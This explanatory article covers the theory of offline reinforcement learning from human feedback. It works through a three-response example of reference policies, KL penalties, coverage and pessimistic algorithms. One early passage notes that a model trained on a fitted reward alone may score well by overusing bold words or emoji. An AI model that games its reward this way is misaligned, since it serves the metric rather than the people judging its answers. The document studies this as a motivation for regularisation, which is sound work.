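# Reference policy assumptions in the theory of offline reinforcement learning from human feedback

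## What is offline RLHF, and what does its theory mean by a reference policy?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers use it when nobody can write down a formula for a good answer but most people can tell which of two answers they prefer. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes its main components: supervised fine-tuning of a pretrained model on example answers, fitting a reward model (a function that scores answers) to human comparisons, and training the language model to produce answers with high scores. In offline RLHF, the comparisons are a fixed set collected before this last stage begins.

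A body of theory on the offline case has developed since 2023. Its theorems bound how far the trained model can fall short of some better model, given the number of comparisons. Almost all of these theorems mention a "reference policy", but the term's meaning varies between papers.

### From comparisons to a trained model

This theory treats a language model as a policy π, a rule that gives each possible response y to a prompt x a probability π(y|x). A response is a string of tokens, the word fragments that a model produces one at a time. Like most of the literature, *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) treats the whole string as one action. The policy picks a response to each prompt, and that response has one reward. This setup is called a contextual bandit.

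Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, an evasive reply (A), a partial answer (B) and a complete answer (C), with true rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1. The model that developers start from, which is the reference policy in this example, gives them probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. Its average reward is 0.90 × 0 + 0.09 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.055. It can produce the best response, but does so only once in a hundred attempts on average.

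To build the dataset, somebody samples two responses to the same prompt and asks a person which is better. If both responses come from the reference policy, then among 1,000 pairs about 810 set A against another copy of A, 162 set A against B, 18 set A against C, 8 set B against B and 2 set B against C. The usual assumption about the person's choice is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

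P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here r is the reward that the person implicitly assigns, which nobody observes directly. When two responses have equal rewards, each is preferred with probability 1/2. In the example, people prefer B to A with probability σ(0.5) ≈ 0.62 and C to A with probability σ(1) ≈ 0.73, so they still choose the worst response over the best more than a quarter of the time. Because each response has a single reward, the model rules out circular preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A), a restriction that Song and colleagues point out.

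The learner then fits a reward function r̂ by maximum likelihood, choosing from a class of candidate functions the one that makes the recorded choices most probable. In *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023) maximise the sum of log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) over all comparisons in the dataset. For two responses, the fitted reward gap is the logarithm of the odds of winning. If B wins 101 of its 162 comparisons with A, the gap is log(101/61) ≈ 0.50, which is correct. The estimated gap between C and A is less reliable because, leaving aside the two B–C pairs, it depends on only 18 comparisons. If C wins 13 of them, the gap is log(13/5) ≈ 0.96, close to the true value of 1, but if C wins 11, the gap is 0.45 and the learner ranks C slightly below B.

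In the last stage the learner looks for the policy that maximises a penalised reward:

E_π[r̂(x, y)] − β · KL(π‖π_ref)

E_π is the average over prompts and over the responses that π gives. KL(π‖π_ref), the reverse Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average under π of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). It is zero when π equals π_ref, and it grows as π puts more probability on responses that are rare under π_ref. β sets how heavily this divergence is penalised. A policy that always answered C would give C a hundred times its reference probability, so its divergence would be log 100 ≈ 4.6. At β = 1, it would incur a penalty of 4.6 for a gain of 0.945 in average reward.

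The reason for a penalty is practical. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, observe that human feedback covers only a tiny fraction of possible interactions, and that a model trained on the fitted reward alone may learn to score well on it by using, for example, a disproportionate number of bold words or emoji. Notation for the penalty's weight varies between papers. Xiong and colleagues use η for the weight written above as β, while Zhao and colleagues and most later papers use it for 1/β. A large η therefore means a strong penalty in Xiong and colleagues' paper but a weak one in papers that use the inverse.

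### What "offline" rules out

"Offline" refers to the human comparisons. Xiong and colleagues define the offline setting as learning from a pre-collected dataset without further interaction with people. If training begins to favour a response that nobody compared, the learner cannot collect new comparisons for it. Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, states the same condition by saying that the fitted model has no influence on what the log contains. Iterative RLHF, by contrast, collects new comparisons as the model changes. According to Xiong and colleagues, the teams behind some well-known models retrained about once a week, sent each new model to crowdworkers, and added their comparisons to the dataset.

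Offline learning in this sense still allows the model to generate text during training. In the example, a learner may sample C a thousand times and look up its fitted reward each time, but it cannot obtain a nineteenth human verdict on A against C. Papers differ in how they use the word "offline". Song and colleagues reserve it for methods such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy directly on the comparisons without sampling new responses. They call the reward-model method "online" because it samples new responses from the current policy. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, count both as offline alignment, since neither gathers new human judgements. The second usage fits the theorems better because their central difficulty is a shortage of human information, and scoring new samples with an old reward model adds none.

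### Four roles under one name

The data policy is the policy that generated the responses people compared. Reinforcement learning texts call it the behaviour policy. The monograph *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies the mismatch between this policy's data and the policy the learner wants as a central challenge of the offline setting.

The anchor policy is the π_ref inside the penalty. In language modelling it is usually the model after supervised fine-tuning.

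The baseline policy is needed because comparisons reveal only differences in reward. Rewards of 10, 10.5 and 11 would produce the same votes as 0, 0.5 and 1, so a learner can use the votes to judge how bad a policy might be only relative to something else. In *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023) therefore subtract the average reward of a fixed distribution, which they call the reference. With the starting model as baseline, the rewards in the example become −0.055, 0.445 and 0.945. Kang applies the same subtraction to every candidate reward, so that the reference policy's average reward is zero under each one.

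The benchmark policy is the one against which a theorem measures the result. Papers also say comparator or target policy.

These roles are easy to confuse because "reference" can mean different ones in different papers. The algorithm of Zhan and colleagues does not penalize departure from any model, so their "reference" is only a baseline. For Huang and colleagues, the reference policy is both the data policy and the anchor policy. Xiong and colleagues keep all four roles separate: a behaviour policy that generated the offline data, an anchor π_0, a baseline π_ref, and a comparator π. They note in a footnote that π_ref is π_0 in most cases.

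The choice of baseline also affects what the theory guarantees. Zhan and colleagues recommend using one of the distributions that generated the data, because their theorem then implies that, with high probability, the learned policy earns at least as much reward as that distribution. Xiong and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for one of their algorithms, but in terms of penalised reward.

By far the most common simplification is to use one policy as both the data policy and the anchor policy. Huang and colleagues assume that both responses in every pair are sampled independently from π_ref, a model typically obtained through supervised fine-tuning, and use the same π_ref in the penalty. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, assume "for simplicity" that π_ref is also the behaviour policy.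 Zhao and colleagues (2024), who study a partly online procedure, call the same π_0 both the reference policy and the data-collector policy. *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025) also samples both candidate responses from π_ref. Song and colleagues write the response distribution as μ and list earlier papers that keep it separate from π_ref, but they set μ = π_ref for their main comparison.

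Using one policy as both the anchor and the source of the data simplifies the notation and also guarantees that every response the optimal policy can give had some chance of entering the dataset. This follows because the policy that maximises the penalised reward gives positive probability to exactly the responses that the anchor policy can give, as Hao, Jiang and Qiu (2026) explain in *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization*. They allow the two policies to differ, so they must assume that the data policy could also have produced those responses. The experiments in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) use a reference policy built from the scores of one model, Alpaca-7B, but response pairs from three models. The paper states that this experiment does not meet the sampling assumption of its main theory.

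### Three benchmarks

The most demanding benchmark is the policy that picks the response with the highest true reward for each prompt. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) uses this benchmark, with no penalty in the comparison. In the example, this policy always answers C and earns a reward of 1.

Other papers compare the learned policy with the optimum of the penalised objective, computed with the true reward instead of the fitted one. These include both papers by Zhao and colleagues and those by Song and colleagues and Hao and colleagues. This benchmark depends on β. At β = 1, it gives A, B and C probabilities of about 0.84, 0.14 and 0.03, and its average true reward is only 0.094. At β = 0.1, the penalty is weak enough that the probability of C rises to about 0.94 and the average true reward to 0.97. The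 shortfall is also measured differently, because it includes the penalty as well as the reward. In their 2025 paper, Zhao and colleagues warn in bold type that their definition of suboptimality depends on η.

The most flexible option is to compare the learned policy with any policy that the data cover well enough. Zhan and colleagues call this the target policy and require coverage of it alone. Huang and colleagues prove a bound that holds for every comparator at once and loosens as the comparator differs more from the data. Their bound is in terms of true reward, without the penalty used in their training method. Xiong and colleagues also allow any comparator in their policy class but score it by penalised reward. In the example, a natural candidate is the policy that always answers B, which has a reward of 0.5. B appears in the data about nine times as often as C, so a bound against "always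 B" may be informative at a sample size too small for a useful bound against "always C".

The gap between these measures is large even with three responses. The next table scores four policies exactly, with no estimation error.

| Policy | Average true reward | Shortfall from "always C" | Shortfall from "always B" | Shortfall from the penalised optimum, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy, untrained | 0.055 | 0.945 | 0.445 | 0.018 |
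| Penalised optimum, β = 1 | 0.094 | 0.906 | 0.406 | 0 |
| Always B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.98 |
| Always C | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 3.68 |

Suppose a theorem states that the learned policy is within 0.02 of optimal. If "optimal" means the penalised optimum at β = 1, the reference policy meets that standard before any training, although it gives the worst response nine times in ten. The policy that always gives the best response misses it by a wide margin. Both results are correct, because with β = 1 and rewards between 0 and 1 the objective puts most of its weight on staying close to the reference policy, and the shortfall measures how well a policy does that. A reader who took "near-optimal" to mean "gives good answers" would draw the wrong conclusion, so a bound means little without its benchmark and, where there is one, the value of β.

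The benchmark also affects how much data a theorem requires. Kang judges the same fitted reward, learned from the same data, against two benchmarks. Earlier results that he cites need a number of comparisons proportional to 1/ε to come within ε of the penalised optimum. His own theorem needs a number proportional to log(1/ε) to choose the top-ranked response with an expected loss of at most ε. For ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, that is 100 comparisons against about 5. The rates differ because the penalised benchmark requires the right probability for every response, while Kang's requires only that the best response be ranked first. His faster rate depends on an extra condition, that under every reward function in the class the best response beats all others by some fixed margin. The rate also omits a constant that could matter a good deal when, as in the example, the best response appears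 in only 2 per cent of pairs.

Most of these papers can now go side by side. "Covered" means that the data represent the policy well.

| Paper | Data policy | Anchor policy | Baseline policy | Benchmark policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Unspecified distribution | None in the objective | Optional reference vector | Highest true reward |
| Zhan and colleagues | Two distributions, μ_0 and μ_1 | None | μ_ref, preferably μ_1 | Any covered policy |
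| Xiong and colleagues | Unspecified behaviour policy | π_0 | π_ref, usually π_0 | Any comparator, by penalised reward |
| Song and colleagues | μ, then set to π_ref | π_ref | None stated | Penalised optimum |
| Huang and colleagues | π_ref | π_ref | None stated | Any covered policy, by true reward |
| Zhao and colleagues, 2025 | π_ref | π_ref | None stated | Penalised optimum |
| Hao and colleagues | μ | π_ref | Not needed | Penalised optimum |

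Hao and colleagues need no baseline because their learner observes numerical rewards. The main results in the 2025 paper by Zhao and colleagues need none for the same reason, and the paper then extends those results to comparisons.

### The routine assumptions

Three further conditions recur so often that papers tend to pass over them in a line.

Full support means that the reference policy gives every response a probability above zero. Huang and colleagues assume it "without loss of generality". If the reference policy never produced C, no comparison in the dataset would involve C, and any policy that used C would have an infinite KL penalty. As Kang notes, penalised training only reweights responses that the base model already supports. The condition is very weak, since even a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰ satisfies it, so the theorems add a separate requirement on coverage.

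Bounded reward means that all rewards lie in a known range, such as 0 to 1 in the 2025 paper by Zhao and colleagues or 0 to some R_max for Huang and colleagues. The theory assumes this because the Bradley-Terry curve flattens at both ends. People choose a response that is better by 5 in 99.3 per cent of comparisons and one that is better by 10 in 99.995 per cent, so votes can barely distinguish the two cases. Zhan and colleagues measure this difficulty with a factor κ, which is one over the smallest slope of the curve within the allowed range. The number of comparisons in their bound grows with κ². κ is about 5 for rewards between 0 and 1, and about 22,000 for rewards between 0 and 10. Huang and colleagues regard this exponential dependence on the range as intrinsic to the Bradley-Terry model.

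Realizability means that the true reward is one of the functions the learner can choose. Zhu and colleagues assume a strict form, in which the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the prompt and response. Huang and colleagues state it for policies, requiring that the class of language models under training contain the optimum of their penalised objective, and they show that this is equivalent to a condition on rewards. Realizability is the hardest of the three assumptions to defend for human judgement, because it requires that some setting of the reward model reproduce the true reward exactly. If the reward model in the example could register only whether a response was evasive, it would have to give B and C the same score, however many comparisons it was trained on.

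## Which responses must the preference data cover?

Realizability means that the true reward is among the learner's candidates. Whether the learner can find it depends on which responses people compared, a property the theory calls coverage. Measures of coverage differ, but they all have to account for information that comparisons can't provide, however many are collected.

### What comparisons cannot reveal

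Votes depend only on differences in reward, so no dataset can show whether "always B" earns 0.5 or 10.5. If people compare responses to the same prompt, adding 10 to every reward for one prompt and 3 to every reward for another doesn't change the votes either. Comparisons do identify the difference in reward between two policies, because both answer the same prompts and the added constants cancel. A cautious learner therefore evaluates a policy by how far its reward might fall below that of a fixed baseline.

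Zhu and colleagues point out that when every response has its own separate reward, the data determine all the reward gaps only if the graph of compared pairs is connected, meaning that a chain of comparisons links any two responses. In the running example, the A–B and A–C comparisons link all three responses, so the gap between B and C would follow even without the two direct comparisons between them. If annotators had compared C and another rare response only with each other, the votes would determine the gap between those two but not how either compares with A or B.

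Zhu and colleagues study linear rewards of the form r = θ·φ, with known features φ and unknown weights θ. Their algorithm subtracts a reference vector v from every response's features. In their example of why this helps, one response has features (1, 1) and another has (1, 0). The difference is (0, 1), so votes between them give information only about the second weight. Without the subtraction, the uncertainty about the first response's reward can be arbitrarily large because it includes the uncertainty about the first weight. With v = (1, 0), the first response becomes (0, 1), a direction that the data cover, and the uncertainty factor is at most 1. Subtracting the same vector everywhere does not change which response is best. As a rule of thumb, they suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as v, which in the running example is A's.

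The baseline distribution μ_ref in FREEHAND, Zhan and colleagues' algorithm, serves the same purpose without features. Any known distribution works in principle, but a poor choice makes the data look much less informative than they are.

### Measures of coverage

The simplest measure of how well data from a policy μ cover another policy π is the largest density ratio, the maximum of π(y|x)/μ(y|x) over all prompts and responses. For "always C" in the running example it is 1/0.01 = 100. A single neglected response can make this number large even if π hardly uses it. A milder measure is the average density ratio under π:

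E_π[π(y|x)/μ(y|x)] = 1 + χ²

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence of π from μ. Take a policy that answers A nine times in ten and C once in ten. Its largest density ratio is 10, but its average density ratio is only 1.9, because the badly covered response makes up a small share of its output.

Both ratios treat every response as a separate unknown. If the reward depends on features, a comparison between two responses also carries information about others that share those features. Zhu and colleagues measure coverage by

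‖Σ^(−1/2) (E_π[φ] − v)‖

Here E_π[φ] is the average feature vector under π, and Σ measures how much the two responses in each compared pair differ in each feature direction. The coverage number is small when the data contain large differences in the direction that separates π from the baseline. Suppose the only feature in the running example is completeness, with values 0, 0.5 and 1. For pairs drawn from the reference policy, the average squared difference in completeness is about 0.059, whose square root is 0.243. The average completeness of "always C" is 0.945 higher than the reference policy's, so its coverage number is 0.945/0.243 ≈ 3.9. The many A–B comparisons now help estimate C's reward, because the learner assumes that the step from B to C is worth as much as the step from A to B.

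That assumption is strong. When rewards are not linear in fixed features, the error bound that Zhu and colleagues prove contains a term that does not shrink with more comparisons. They leave removing this term as an open problem.

Zhan and colleagues define a coefficient for any class of reward functions. For a candidate reward r, call (r*(a) − r*(b)) − (r(a) − r(b)) its gap error on the pair (a, b), where r* is the true reward. Their coefficient is the largest value, over all candidates, of

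average gap error with a from π and b from μ_ref, divided by the root-mean-square gap error on the data

with zero as its minimum. A large value means that some candidate reward fits the compared pairs well and yet misjudges how much better π is than the baseline. The benchmark policy and the baseline policy enter together, so neither has a coverage number of its own.

This definition explains why Zhan and colleagues recommend taking μ_ref from the data. In their setting, the two responses in a pair come from distributions μ_0 and μ_1. If μ_ref = μ_1, the pairs in the numerator differ from the pairs in the data only in their first response, so the coefficient is at most the square root of the largest density ratio between π and μ_0. If one policy generates both responses and also serves as the baseline, and the reward class is unrestricted, the coefficient equals √(χ²/2), which is 2.2 for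 "always B". If the developers had chosen "always C" as the baseline, the coefficient for the same benchmark would be 7.5, because every estimate would involve the poorly measured reward of C. The required number of comparisons grows with the square of the coefficient, so this choice alone would raise it about elevenfold.

The next table gives the values for five policies, with the reference policy as both data policy and baseline.

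| Policy | Largest density ratio | Average density ratio | Coefficient of Zhan and colleagues, any reward | Same, reward linear in completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Penalised optimum, β = 1 | 2.5 | 1.05 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| A 90 per cent, C 10 per cent | 10 | 1.9 | 0.67 | 0.19 |
| Always B | 11 | 11 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| Always C | 100 | 100 | 7.0 | 3.9 |

Single-policy coverage requires a moderate number only in the benchmark's row. All-policy coverage requires one in the row of every policy the learner might choose, and the worst case in this example is "always C". The gap between the two conditions is much larger for real text. If a model gives each token of a 100-token answer a probability of one half, the whole answer has a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and the policy that always writes that answer has a density ratio of about 10³⁰. All-policy coverage by density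 ratios is therefore unattainable for long answers. Single-policy coverage is plausible only for benchmarks that, like the data policy, spread their probability over many answers, or for reward classes in which data about one answer gives information about others.

People who are still collecting data can improve its coverage. Zhu and colleagues suggest comparing the two responses whose feature difference the existing pairs cover worst. They also analyse rankings of several responses, which give a comparison for every pair ranked. Ranking four samples instead of two raises the chance that C is among them from about 2 per cent to about 4 per cent.

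### Why the highest fitted reward can mislead

Zhu and colleagues prove that the obvious way to use a fitted reward, choosing the policy that maximises it, can fail where their pessimistic method succeeds. They show that there is a problem with four possible responses, and a distribution of comparisons, on which this greedy policy has an expected loss of at least 0.1 for every sample size n above 1. On the same problem, the pessimistic method's loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n with high probability.

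A variation on the running example shows how rare responses mislead a greedy learner. Suppose the reference policy occasionally produces another worthless response, D, with a true reward of 0, and the dataset contains one comparison of D with A, which D wins with probability 1/2. If D wins, the likelihood keeps rising as the estimated gap grows, so the fitted gap goes to the largest value allowed, 1. C, which won 13 of its 18 comparisons with A, has a fitted gap of 0.96, so the greedy learner chooses D. With ten such responses, each compared once with A, the chance that at least one wins is 99.9 per cent. Collecting more data does not necessarily help, because a language model keeps producing new responses that appear in the dataset only once.

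Splitting the loss into parts shows what kind of coverage a greedy learner needs. Write J(π) for the true average reward of π minus that of the baseline, and Ĵ(π) for the learner's estimate of it. If the learner chooses π̂ and the benchmark is π*, then

J(π*) − J(π̂) = [J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)]

The middle bracket is never positive, because π̂ has the highest estimate. The left bracket is the error on the benchmark, which single-policy coverage controls. The right bracket is the amount by which the learner overestimates π̂, the policy it chose. Controlling this overestimate for a greedy learner generally requires all-policy coverage, because nobody knows in advance which policy the learner will choose, and maximisation favours policies whose estimates are too high.

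A pessimistic learner uses an estimate Ĵ(π) that is a lower bound on the true value J(π) for every policy at once. It therefore never overestimates the policy it chooses, and only the estimation error on the benchmark policy remains in the bound on its suboptimality. The data then need to cover only the benchmark policy, a condition called single-policy coverage.

A simplified version of the running example shows the effect. Suppose annotators give numerical scores instead of comparing responses, and they score 100 samples from the reference policy. A, B and C appear about 90, 9 and 1 times. Suppose also that the average scores happen to be right. A pessimistic learner subtracts an allowance for error of 1/√count from each:

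| Response | Count | Average score | Allowance | Pessimistic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 0 | 0.11 | −0.11 |
| B | 9 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The pessimistic learner chooses B and the greedy learner chooses C. The greedy learner is right here, and the pessimistic learner gets 0.5 less reward. If the single score for C had been a fluke and its true reward were 0, the greedy learner would have got 0.5 less than "always B", and the pessimistic learner would have matched it. The same 100 scores could occur in either case. With 200 samples and the same averages, C's pessimistic score rises to 0.29 and B's to 0.26, so the pessimistic learner switches to C.

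Zhu and colleagues apply the same idea to linear rewards. They score each policy by its fitted advantage over the reference vector, minus the product of its feature-based coverage number and a bound on the error in the fitted weights. With d features and n comparisons, the loss is at most a constant times √(d/n) times the benchmark's coverage number. They also prove a lower bound of the same form, so no method can improve on that rate by more than a constant factor across all problems with a given level of coverage. In one remark, they use "reference policy" in yet another sense, to mean any policy that replaces the optimal one in the guarantee, which is the role of a benchmark.

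### FREEHAND step by step

FREEHAND starts with the usual maximum-likelihood fit and keeps every candidate reward whose log-likelihood is within a slack ζ of the best one. The slack grows with the logarithm of the number of effectively different reward functions in the class, and with the desired confidence. For each policy, the algorithm finds the kept reward that minimizes the policy's advantage over μ_ref. It returns the policy whose minimum advantage is highest.

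We can apply these steps to the running example, in which B won 101 of its 162 comparisons with A, and C won 13 of its 18 with A. With A as the baseline for simplicity, the two B–C pairs left out, and ζ = 2, the kept rewards include gaps as low as 0.18 between B and A and −0.04 between C and A. The maximum-likelihood fit puts C well ahead, but among policies that always give the same response, FREEHAND prefers "always B".

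The algorithm may also mix responses. A policy that answers B 80% of the time and C 20% of the time has a worst case of about 0.27, better than the 0.18 for always answering B. This is because the slack is shared across the whole dataset, so if a reward function uses all of it to lower B's reward, none is left to lower C's. Subtracting a separate allowance from each response, as in the table above, misses this benefit.

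With probability at least 1 − δ, the guarantee for any benchmark π is

J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ √( c · C² · κ² · log(𝒩/δ) / N )

N is the number of comparisons, C is the coefficient of Zhan and colleagues for π and μ_ref, κ is the factor for the flattening of the Bradley-Terry curve, 𝒩 counts the effectively different reward functions, and c is a constant. The proof has four steps:

1. With high probability the true reward is among those that the algorithm keeps.
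2. Every kept reward predicts the reward gaps in the data with a mean squared error of at most about κ² log(𝒩/δ)/N.
3. Because the true reward is in the set, the chosen policy does at least as well in truth as in its worst case, so the loss cannot exceed the amount by which the algorithm underestimates the benchmark.
4. The coefficient C converts the error on the data into an error on the benchmark.

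In the running example with N = 1,000, an unrestricted reward class and the reference policy as baseline, setting c and the logarithm to 1 gives a bound of 0.36 against "always B" and 1.13 against "always C". The bound against "always C" guarantees nothing, because rewards lie between 0 and 1. The bound against "always B" guarantees a reward of at least 0.14, compared with 0.055 for the untrained model. These figures are optimistic, because c and the logarithm are larger than 1 in practice.

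The same reasoning explains why the returned policy is, with high probability, no worse than the baseline. The baseline's advantage over itself is zero under every reward function, and FREEHAND returns a policy whose worst-case advantage is at least zero. When there are too few comparisons to show that any other policy is better, the algorithm may return the baseline itself. A developer who chose a rarely sampled and poorly understood policy as the baseline would get the same formal guarantee, but only of doing no worse than a policy that might be bad.

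Neither method is practical for large models in its original form. Zhu and colleagues say their algorithm may not be directly implementable for neural networks, and mention the penalty for moving away from the original model as one substitute. The anchor policy is connected to pessimism because keeping a policy close to the model that produced the data discourages rare responses. But at a fixed β, the KL penalty on C depends only on C's reference probability. It stays the same whether annotators compared C with other responses 18 times or 18,000 times, whereas a statistical allowance shrinks as the number of comparisons grows.

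Zhan and colleagues describe the last step of FREEHAND as computationally hard in general. They propose replacing the confidence set with a term that penalises candidate rewards for fitting the votes badly, then alternating between improving the policy and making the reward less favourable to it. Kang and Oh (2025), in *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, develop a version of this approach and prove a bound for it. In their algorithm, APPO, the policy maximises its advantage over the data policy, which the paper calls the reference policy. The reward function minimises the same advantage but incurs a penalty when its reward gaps on pairs from the data differ from those of the fitted reward.

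APPO matches FREEHAND in the number of human-labelled comparisons it needs, but it needs more unlabelled data, in proportion to 1/ε⁴ for an accuracy of ε, compared with 1/ε² for FREEHAND. That is often a good trade, since unlabelled samples take no annotator time. However, the theorem requires the penalty weight to exceed the largest density ratio between the optimal policy and the data policy, which a developer would not normally know. Kang and Oh use a fixed weight in their experiments and find that APPO learns successfully over a wide range of values.

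Those experiments use simulated robot-arm tasks, with preference labels computed from the true reward rather than collected from people. Across 16 combinations of task and dataset size, APPO had the best average rank of the five methods that learned from preferences, 2.1 against 2.3 for the next best. The runner-up uses the same reward model with a standard offline learning method, so the two differ mainly in how they turn the reward into a policy. Which did better depended heavily on the task. With 500 comparisons, APPO succeeded in 64 per cent of attempts at pressing a button behind a wall, and the runner-up in 0.3 per cent. On a sweeping task, APPO succeeded in 27 per cent of attempts and the runner-up in 87 per cent. The experiments show that a provably pessimistic method can run on neural networks, but they are weak evidence that provable pessimism improves results in general.

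### Whole responses or single steps

So far, this section has treated a response as one action. Reinforcement learning more often treats behaviour as a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions over H steps. For text, the state can be the prompt plus the text already written, and the action is the next token. Coverage then has two possible meanings. Trajectory coverage compares how often the benchmark and the data policy produce each complete sequence. Per-step coverage, also called state-action coverage, compares how often they take each action in each state at each step.

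Suppose there is only one state, and at each of 10 steps the data policy takes the right action half the time, independently of the other steps. For the policy that always takes the right action, the per-step density ratio is 2 and the trajectory density ratio is 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Zhan and colleagues state that the trajectory ratio can equal the per-step ratio raised to the power H, the number of steps, as it does here. The gap is even larger in the instance in their printed proof, where the trajectory ratio is infinite because the data never contain the benchmark's trajectory.

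Per-step coverage can be enough in ordinary offline reinforcement learning, where the dataset records a reward after each step. Zhan and colleagues prove that it is not always enough when people compare whole trajectories, even if the true reward is a sum of per-step rewards. In a text version of their counterexample, every answer has an opening and a closing, each of which can be polite or blunt. Half the answers in the dataset open politely and close bluntly, and the other half do the reverse. One possible reward function assigns 1 to each polite part and 0 to each blunt part, and another reverses these values.

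Every answer in this dataset earns exactly 1 under both rewards, so each comparison is equally likely to go either way, and no number of comparisons can distinguish the two rewards. The best answer earns 2 under either reward, but it is polite throughout under one and blunt throughout under the other. Any policy's shortfalls from these maximums add up to 2, so it must fall short by at least 1 under one of the rewards. Yet the per-step density ratio is only 2, because each kind of opening and each kind of closing appears in half the data. Trajectory coverage does reveal the problem, because the data contain no fully polite answer.

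Zhan and colleagues also prove a lower bound that depends on trajectory coverage. If the trajectory density ratio can be as large as C, then for large N every method has an expected loss at least proportional to √((C − 1)/N) on some problem. FREEHAND's upper bound nearly matches this dependence on C and N. Kang and Oh take these results to mean that trajectory coverage is essential in offline preference learning.

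A later result appears to contradict that reading. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, prove a guarantee for learning from comparisons of whole trajectories in which only the per-step density ratio of the benchmark appears. Apart from constants for the comparison model, and with an exact function class and enough rounds of training, the leading term in the loss is

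H² · √(C_sa/n)

where C_sa is the per-step density ratio and n is the number of compared pairs. Their algorithm fits a per-step reward to the comparisons and estimates each policy's advantage over the data policy pessimistically, so the baseline is again the source of the data.

The two results are compatible because Ren and Xie assume that the data policy is Markov, meaning that its choice of action depends only on the current state. The counterexample violates this assumption. If the opening and closing are two steps with one state each, a Markov policy chooses the tone of the closing without regard to the tone of the opening, so it cannot guarantee that the two always differ. If it were polite half the time at each step, a quarter of the answers would be polite throughout and a quarter blunt throughout, and comparing these answers would soon show which tone people prefer.

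The inequality behind Ren and Xie's proof expresses the same point. Let g be the error in the estimated reward at each step. For a Markov data policy,

(E_π[sum of g])² ≤ H · C_sa · E_μ[(sum of g)²]

In the counterexample, the errors cancel in every trajectory of the data, so the right-hand side is zero while the left-hand side is not. This cannot happen when the data policy chooses actions independently at each step. Suppose it flips a fair coin between two actions at each of H steps, and the error is +1 for one action and −1 for the other. The mean squared total error is then H under the data policy and H² under the benchmark, whose errors all have the same sign. The ratio is H, which is within the limit of 2H, whereas the trajectory density ratio is 2^H. For 100 steps, these ratios are 100 and about 10³⁰.

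The Markov assumption helps less for language models than one would expect from these numbers. A language model is Markov if the state is the entire text so far, because that text determines its next-token probabilities. But then the last state and action together contain the whole response, so the per-step density ratio at the last step equals the trajectory density ratio. In the example of the polite and blunt answers, the state now includes the opening, and the data never contain a polite closing after a polite opening, so per-step coverage fails as well. Ren and Xie's result improves on trajectory coverage only when many different histories lead to the same state. This is natural for a robot whose position captures what matters about its past. For text, it would require a summary of the answer so far that captures everything relevant to the reward and to the data policy's next choice.

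Their guarantee also requires a reward that adds up over steps. In a separate result on trajectories with numerical labels, Ren and Xie consider tasks that succeed only if every step does, such as a proof that one error invalidates. They show that any offline learner may need a number of trajectories that grows like 2^H on such tasks, even if the per-step density ratio is at most 2. For H = 20, their bound implies that an expected loss below 1/8 can require more than 260,000 trajectories. The constants for the comparison model may hide a further dependence on H. The corresponding factor in the bound of Zhan and colleagues is κ, which increases with the reward range, and that range increases with H if each step can earn up to 1.

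Another option is to change what people compare. Zhan and colleagues analyse data in which annotators see the same state and choose between two next actions. Choosing the action with the highest fitted value at each step then works without explicit pessimism, provided that the best action usually beats the others by a clear margin. The coverage condition applies to states and actions instead of whole trajectories, but it is still demanding. The dataset must contain the states that an optimal policy visits and the actions it takes there, and one of the two actions in each comparison must come from a distribution that covers all the alternatives. For text, the dataset must therefore include the partial answers that an excellent response would pass through. Annotators must also judge each next step by how good the answer would be with the best possible continuation, which is harder than judging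 a finished answer.

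## Which policy is optimal under each penalty for leaving the reference?

If the learner knows the true reward exactly, coverage no longer matters, and the learner only has to decide how much closeness to the anchor policy to give up for reward. That decision depends heavily on the measure of closeness. In the running example, four measures can each give an average reward of 0.416, but the probability of C, the rare best response, is 0.36 under one and 0.08 under another. An error in C's score would therefore harm the first policy's performance far more than the second's.

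### The condition that every optimum satisfies

Most penalties in this literature are f-divergences. Write ρ for the density ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). An f-divergence applies a convex function f, with f(1) = 0, to the density ratio and averages the result under the reference policy:

D_f(π‖π_ref) = E_ref[f(ρ)]

The choice f(t) = t log t gives the reverse KL, f(t) = −log t gives the forward KL, and f(t) = ½(t − 1)² gives half the chi-squared divergence. *f-Divergence constrained policy improvement* (Belousov and Peters, 2018) derives the optimal policy for the whole class of f-divergences. The paper uses "reverse KL" for the divergence that the RLHF literature calls forward KL.

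For each prompt, the learner maximises the average reward minus β times the divergence. The probabilities must sum to 1, and none may be negative. The standard method attaches a multiplier λ to the first requirement and a multiplier κ(y) ≥ 0 to the second. Setting the derivative with respect to π(y) to zero then gives

r(y) − β·f′(ρ(y)) − λ + κ(y) = 0

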